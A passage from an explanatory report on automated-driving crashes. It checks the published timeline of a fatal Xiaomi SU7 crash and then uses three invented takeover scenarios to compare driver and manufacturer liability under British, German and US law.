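| 10:44:26 to 10:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier |
| 10:44:28 | The car triggers an automatic emergency call |

Most press accounts match this timeline, with some minor errors. Fortune (2025) reported that the system had been on for less than 20 minutes; it had been on for 17 minutes and 7 seconds before the obstacle warning. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) placed the crash at midnight, and one line of Caixin Global's *Deadly Crash Casts Shadow Over Xiaomi's EV Ambitions* (2025) placed it on a Monday. It happened on a Saturday at about 10:44 p.m., as the Caixin Global article reports elsewhere.

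The reports differ more on the final seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* says that the driver took over within a second and crashed three seconds later. TechNode reports that at most three seconds passed between the warning and manual control. Both fit the timeline, but three seconds is the longest gap it allows between takeover and crash. Because the times are in whole seconds, the one-second response could also have been anything from almost zero to almost two seconds. Even the longer time would be faster than the average takeover in experiments, so the driver may already have seen the barriers.

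Carscoops and TRT World's *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (2025) both give 97 km/h as the speed at impact. But Xiaomi called this only the last speed the system could confirm before the collision, so the car may have been going slower when it hit the barrier.

These figures allow a rough check of whether the driver could have stopped. The car slowed from 116 to 97 km/h in the two to four seconds after the warning. If it slowed steadily, it covered between 59 and 118 metres. Full braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, would stop a car from 116 km/h in 65 metres. The car travelled about 32 metres in the second before the driver took over, which left between 27 and 86 metres. A driver who braked fully at once could just have stopped within the longest of these distances, but not within the shortest. The two-second uncertainty in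 the published timeline therefore makes it impossible to tell from these figures whether the crash was still avoidable after the warning.

The timeline also doesn't show what the driver could have seen beforehand, which matters most in assisted driving. Zhu reported in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* that the road authority had closed the lane for repairs and diverted traffic. To judge the driver, investigators would need to know where the warning signs stood and how well she could see them at night. They would also need to know when the car's sensors first detected the barriers in order to judge the car.

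Xiaomi gave its data to the police. According to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, the city of Tongling set up a special investigation team. By December 2026 the authorities did not appear to have published any findings, so the public account of the last seconds before the crash still comes from the company whose car crashed. That account may be accurate, but its source is a good reason to want the raw data checked.

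### Six questions in a fixed order

An investigator who starts with the collision will probably notice the driver's last mistake first. Once people know that she steered into another car, her error seems obvious, and they may overlook a late request. Asking the same six questions in the same order reduces that risk:

1. **Mode:** who was driving at each moment in the last 30 seconds?
2. **Validity:** did the takeover request meet the rules, and could this person perceive it?
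3. **Time:** how long did she have before the hazard, and could the car have warned her sooner?
4. **Response:** what did she do, and when?
5. **Cause:** would the crash have happened if she, the car or another driver had acted properly?
6. **Explanation:** had the provider told her about this switching condition and what to do?

No statute prescribes this procedure, and courts give the answers different weight. In a British prosecution, the first two questions may settle whether the driver is immune, while an American jury can consider all six. Investigators can answer most of the first four questions from the recorder's data. They need a reconstruction of the crash for the fifth, and the provider's records of what each driver saw and practised for the sixth.

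Three invented crashes show how the procedure works. Ana, Karim and Ruth are each travelling at 108 km/h in cars with conditional automation and a ten-second transition period. For the British results, we assume that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the government has authorised the cars.

| Question | Ana | Karim | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | System until second 6, then Ana | System throughout | System until second 1.5, then Ruth |
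| Validity | Clear chime, symbol and vibration | The same | The same, but too late to help |
| Time | 15 seconds before roadworks | 15 seconds before roadworks | 2 seconds before a stationary car |
| Response | Takes over at second 6 and changes lanes | None | Grabs the wheel and brakes at second 1.5 |
| Cause | Hits a car in the next lane at second 8 | A van hits his car from behind at second 14, as it is stopping | Hits the stationary car at second 2 |
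| Explanation | Told to look at the road before taking the wheel | Told that the car might stop in a traffic lane | Told about requests, but no advice could have helped |

### Ana: takeover at second 6, crash at second 8

Ana got a fair warning and still had four seconds of the transition period left when she took over. The most important question is who started the lane change. Regulation 157 requires the recorder to log the start of an automated lane change if it came within the five seconds before the driver overrode the system. Ana's log has no such entry, so she started the lane change herself.

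In Britain, a prosecutor could probably charge her with careless driving. Her immunity for inherited situations would not apply, because her own steering caused the crash, not something the car had done. A conviction would still depend on how much allowance the court made for her having only just looked up. If the log had recorded the car starting to move across at second 5, she would have had a good chance of keeping her immunity. Ordinary motor insurance would pay the people in the other car.

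Under German law, Ana did not breach her duty during the handover, because she took over without delay. The keeper's insurer would pay the other driver. Ana would have to disprove her fault, which would be difficult because she changed lanes into a car beside her. It is less certain whether a court would also reduce the other driver's claim, for example because he was speeding.

An American jury would probably give Ana the larger share of the fault. Her lawyers could argue that the alarm created a sudden emergency, but the manufacturer could answer that the roadworks were 15 seconds away and that she could have stayed in her lane. Her exact share is unpredictable, and in Florida a share above half would normally end her own claim for damages. The log adds to the uncertainty because the two seconds it shows between takeover and collision could have been anywhere from about one to three, and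 a jury might excuse a mistake after one second but not after three.

### Karim: no response, crash at second 14

Karim's car began its minimal risk manoeuvre at second 10 and braked at 3 metres per second squared. By second 14 it had slowed to 65 km/h. If the van behind started at the same speed and never braked, it would have closed only 24 metres in those four seconds, so it must have been following less than a second behind, and its driver was probably careless too. If the van had been going faster, the gap could have been longer, so investigators would also need its speed.

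The log does not show why Karim failed to respond. He may have been asleep, absorbed in a film or seriously ill, and these cases are very different in law.

In Britain, Karim is in the same position as the woman in the lorry crash. His immunity ended at second 10, and unless he was ill, a prosecutor could charge him for failing to respond. He would still be immune if the car had caused the crash by breaking its own rules, such as by stopping in the lane when it should have used an empty hard shoulder. The van's insurer would probably pay most of the compensation, with an uncertain deduction from Karim's share.

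In Germany, a record showing a takeover request but no later change of control would be strong evidence that Karim broke his duty to take over without delay, unless he was incapable of acting. A court dividing the loss between the two vehicles' keepers would probably assign the larger share to the van's keeper because the van was following so closely, but Karim's inaction and where the system stopped the car could change the division.

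Many American states presume that a driver who hits a vehicle from behind was negligent, which would again put most of the fault on the van's driver. Karim could share the fault, and so could the manufacturer if his lawyers proved that a reasonable alternative design would have got the car to the hard shoulder. It is harder to predict whether a prosecutor would charge Karim, because general laws on careless or reckless driving were not written for people who ignore a takeover request.

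### Ruth: a request two seconds before impact

The log records that Ruth was driving when her car hit the stationary one. Anyone who read only that entry would blame the wrong party, because she had been in control for only half a second. The log might even give the same time for the takeover and the collision.

The system issued the handover request 60 metres from the stationary car. For a system with a maximum speed of 110 km/h, UNECE requires sensors that can detect objects at least 110 metres ahead. A car travelling at 108 km/h could stop in that distance by braking at about 4 metres per second squared. Even when the request came, full braking on a dry road would have stopped the car in 56 metres. The log records no emergency manoeuvre, so the system apparently neither braked for the obstacle nor requested a handover in time. The manufacturer would have a better defence if another vehicle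 had hidden the obstacle until the last moment, or if the road had been unexpectedly slippery.

In Britain, Ruth would almost certainly be immune, because the transition period had not ended and a careful driver could not have avoided the crash in the half-second after taking over. The car's insurer would pay the victims, including Ruth, and the regulator could act against the company. The main uncertainty would be how much the insurer could recover from the manufacturer.

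Under German law, a court would probably find Ruth not at fault because she responded without delay. The prosecution or an injured person could still argue that the danger was so obvious that she should have taken over before the request, for example if police lights had been flashing ahead for several seconds. The keeper's insurer would pay the people in the other car, but Ruth would probably have to claim against the manufacturer for her own injuries.

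In the United States, the manufacturer would probably bear most or all of the fault, because the system allowed Ruth to look away and then failed to deal with a stationary car. A jury could still give her a small share if it thought she had ignored obvious signs. Her greater difficulty would be proving a design defect, because she would need to know when the sensors first detected the car. Regulation 157 does not require the recorder to keep that information, so she might have to get it from the manufacturer she was suing.
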